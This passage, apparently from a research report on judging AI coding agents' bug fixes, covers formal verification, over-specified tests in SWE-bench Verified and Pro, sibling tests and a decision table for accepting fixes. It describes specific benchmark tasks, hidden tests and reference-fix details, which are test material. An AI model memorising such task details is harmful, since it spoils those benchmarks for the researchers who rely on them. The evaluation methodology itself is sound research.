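The paper concludes from the third row that formal specifications close the gap, because hardly any fixes that passed the tests failed verification. But the search in the second row can find any difference from the reference fix, while the proof in the third covers only what the specification mentions.

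In the last row, agents that wrote their own specifications lost only 0.1 points to verification, but when model auditors examined the specifications behind the fixes that had passed the hidden tests, they found 50.5% of those specifications faulty. A proof can't reveal a mistake in the requirement it starts from. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would write that rule into the specification, and a verifier could then prove fix C correct for every year.

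The result therefore depends on who writes the specification. The agent that built the benchmark's specifications had seen the reference fix and the developers' tests, which nobody has for a new bug. When an agent had only the issue and the repository, 56% of its specifications passed the audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the behavior the issue required, which is also the most common fault in fixes and tests.

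The proof also doesn't fully cover the program itself, because the verifier checks a model of the fix written in the verifier's own language and assumes that its summary of each existing function the fix calls is correct. The researchers extensively tested whether the model and summaries match the real code, and had language models look for mismatches, but they acknowledge that the claim as a whole isn't proven.

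A correct specification helped the agent write better fixes. Some of the improvement came from revealing which functions to change, but the formal specifications still gave 6.9 points more than telling the agent only where to make the change. English versions of the specifications did at least as well on the hidden tests. A team can get some of this benefit without a verifier by writing down the required behaviors before the agent starts.

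### Tests that reject correct fixes

An *over-specified* test checks for a detail that the requirement leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, whose login form had stopped limiting the length of a username. The issue called for restoring the HTML attribute `maxlength`. The developers' test checked that the value stored in the form was the integer 255. A fix that stored the string `'255'` produced the same HTML but failed the test because the value was not an integer.

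An issue with Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, led to a more serious mismatch. The issue was a request for Pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The developers chose the cache directory instead, and their test required it. None of the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed the test, including those that used the location named in the issue.

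To find such tests, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue with its hidden tests. They flagged a task if both models predicted the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This method flagged 89% of a set of tasks that human reviewers had found over-specified, and 4% of tasks known to be fine. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%).

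A test that a model considers too strict may not have rejected any correct fixes, so the researchers collected 2,186 fixes for the flagged tasks from the 30 leading submissions. All of these fixes had failed the tests for the issue but passed the regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests to remove the unstated requirements, without seeing any of these fixes. Each rewritten test had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on both the reference fix and every fix that had passed the original test.

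With these relaxed tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 fixes (61%) passed. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one demand in the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes for those tasks then passed. Most of the fixes that passed this way came from five tasks. In four of the five, the fixes they inspected handled the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong fixes too, so Aggarwal and Hu treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks per submission as an upper bound.

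For the Django bug with JSON in single quotation marks, the developers' test included one case that the ticket didn't ask for, a dictionary with a tuple as a key. After Aggarwal and Hu removed that case, all 20 rejected fixes passed.

But that unfair case was the only one in the test that the overfitted fix of Ahmed and colleagues got wrong, so the test rejected a wrong fix for a bad reason. Without that case, their fix would probably pass too, although it mangles invalid input and hides dates in fields that have their own encoder. A sibling test with a date in such a field could catch it.

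### How common over-specified tests are

Other audits also found that the problem is common, but they measured it differently. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, according to Wu and colleagues. Aggarwal and Hu report that OpenAI found tests that reject correct fixes in at least 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. Still, the 82 tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have such tests, which is compatible with the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged.

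Liu and colleagues found lax tests in 30% of the training tasks they audited for Arctic-SWE, but they also found tests that were too strict. In 6.9% of the 17,861 tasks, the tests required behavior that the issue never mentioned, so the researchers added it to the issue. They rejected another 23% because the tests were too restrictive or checked something else. Adding the behavior to the issue is often better than loosening the test, if the project really requires that behavior.

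Strengthening tests can make them over-specified. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks before publishing their SWE-ABS results. Wu and colleagues report that in 53 tasks, some of the new tests depended on particular behavior of the reference fix, so the researchers revised or removed them.

Some tests would reject every fix. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would catch particular wrong patches, then ran 111 of them on the reference fix. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan re-examined six of these failures and found a definite bug in each test, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behavior. The tests covered only 11 tasks, and newer models write valid tests more often.

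### What one sibling test does to 229 fixes

In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, 229 fixes passed the shown test. Of these, 179 were correct and 50 were wrong according to the developers' tests. We can illustrate the trade-off between missed faults and mistaken rejections by assuming that a sibling test catches 60% of the wrong fixes and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

The sibling test rejects 30 wrong fixes and about 9 correct ones, so about 23% of its rejections are mistaken. It still accepts 20 wrong fixes among about 190, which lowers the share of accepted fixes that are wrong from 21.8% to 10.5%.

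In general, if there are *C* correct and *W* wrong fixes, and a test rejects a fraction *f* of the correct ones and *s* of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted fixes that are wrong = *W*(1 − *s*) / [*W*(1 − *s*) + *C*(1 − *f*)],

share of rejections that are mistaken = *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Ws*).

The first share falls only if *s* is greater than *f*. The second can be high even for a good test if most of the fixes are correct. If 95% of an agent's fixes were correct, the same sibling test would reject 3 wrong fixes and almost 5 correct ones in every 100, so most of its rejections would be mistaken.

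A second sibling test helps if it catches different faults. Suppose it has the same two rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It then catches 60% of the 20 wrong fixes that got past the first test. If it catches only faults that the first test already caught, it stops no more wrong fixes but can still reject correct ones:

| Tests | Correct fixes accepted | Wrong fixes accepted | Accepted fixes that are wrong | Rejections that are mistaken |
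|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown test only | 179 | 50 | 21.8% | – |
| One sibling | 170 | 20 | 10.5% | 23% |
| Two siblings with independent errors | 162 | 8 | 4.7% | 29% |
| Two siblings that catch the same faults | 162 | 20 | 11.0% | 37% |

In the last row, adding the second sibling makes the result slightly worse than using the first alone. Tests of February in 2028 and 2032 are a pair like this because both catch only fix A, though a valid test of this kind wouldn't reject a correct fix. The tests for 1900 and 2000 do better than an independent pair because each catches the wrong fixes that the other misses.

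The independent second sibling test stops 12 more wrong fixes but also rejects 8 or 9 more correct ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A team working on payments would probably use it, but a team fixing the layout of an internal page might not.

The assumed 5% is optimistic for a test that nobody has checked. In Guo and colleagues' final trial, on GPT-5.4 patches, 18% of the rejections based on generated tests were mistaken, even though every test had first failed on the old code. Only about 30% of the patches in that trial that changed any code were acceptable. If that share also holds for the patches that got a usable test, the tests must have rejected correct patches at about half the rate of wrong ones. At that ratio, a sibling test that caught 60% of the wrong fixes would reject about 31% of the correct ones, and roughly two-thirds of its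 rejections among the 229 fixes here would be mistaken.

Wu and colleagues cite a worse result from SWT-Bench, a benchmark for generated tests. When its researchers used such tests to filter fixes, 47.8% of the fixes they kept were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter kept only a fifth of all correct fixes.

A team can recover correct fixes that fail the sibling test by reading each failure before rejecting the fix. With one sibling test at the assumed rates, this means reading 39 failures. If the team judged them all correctly, it would accept all 179 correct fixes along with the 20 wrong ones that passed the sibling test, so 10.1% of the accepted fixes would be wrong. Finding those 20 would take another test or a careful reading of the patches themselves.

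### Deciding whether to accept the fix

The results of the shown test, the sibling test and the regression tests can combine in eight ways:

| Shown test | Sibling test | Regression tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Pass | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Pass | Uncertain: the fix may be incomplete or the sibling over-specified |
| Passes | Passes | Fail | Uncertain: the fix may have broken something, or an old test may expect the faulty behavior |
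| Passes | Fails | Fail | Reject, once one of the failures is confirmed |
| Fails | Passes | Pass | Uncertain: the shown test may be over-specified |
| Fails | Passes | Fail | Reject, once one of the failures is confirmed |
| Fails | Fails | Pass or fail | Reject, once one of the failures is confirmed |

These verdicts are valid only if the tests ran. A timeout or a missing package is neither a pass nor a failure, so the reviewer should correct the problem and rerun the test.

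One confirmed failure is enough to reject a fix, but it is worth confirming one even when several tests fail, because a single broken import can make all of them fail.

A reviewer can settle an uncertain verdict like this:

1. Rule out causes other than the fix. Rerun the failing test a few times to see whether the result changes. If a regression test fails, run it on the old code as well. If it fails there too, the fix didn't cause the failure.
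2. Find the part of the requirement that covers the tested condition, and write down which results it allows. Someone who hasn't seen the fix should do this if possible.
3. If the requirement rules out the fix's result, reject the fix.
4. If the requirement allows the fix's result, the test is at fault. Loosen or remove the unfair demand, check that the test still rejects a known wrong fix, and run it again.
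5. If the requirement doesn't settle the matter, ask whoever is responsible for it. Leave the verdict at "uncertain" and don't merge the fix until they answer.

Most cases for the February function are easy to judge. A reviewer should reject a fix that returns 29 for 1900, because the correct answer under the Gregorian rule is 28. A sibling test that fails because it requires a helper called `is_leap_year` is over-specified. A regression test might expect 28 days in February 2024 because somebody copied the old program's answer. A correct fix will fail that test, so the team should change it. But if a fix fails a test for February 1500, the verdict is uncertain until someone decides which calendar applies.

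The fourth step can relax a test too much. Aggarwal and Hu point out that their relaxed test for Pylint accepts almost any absolute path that names the program, so a fix that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would pass, although nothing in the issue supports that location. A fairer test would accept the directory the issue names and any other the standard allows for such data.

If the answer in the fifth step adds a requirement, the agent should get it in writing and revise the fix. The revised fix then needs a sibling test that the agent has had no feedback from.

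Forcing every "uncertain" verdict into an accept or a reject can do harm. When automatic checks couldn't settle a case, Guo and colleagues passed it to a small language model that could accept, reject or abstain. The model abstained on only 13 of 85 cases and made 19 of the system's 21 mistaken rejections. People also disagree about such cases. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.
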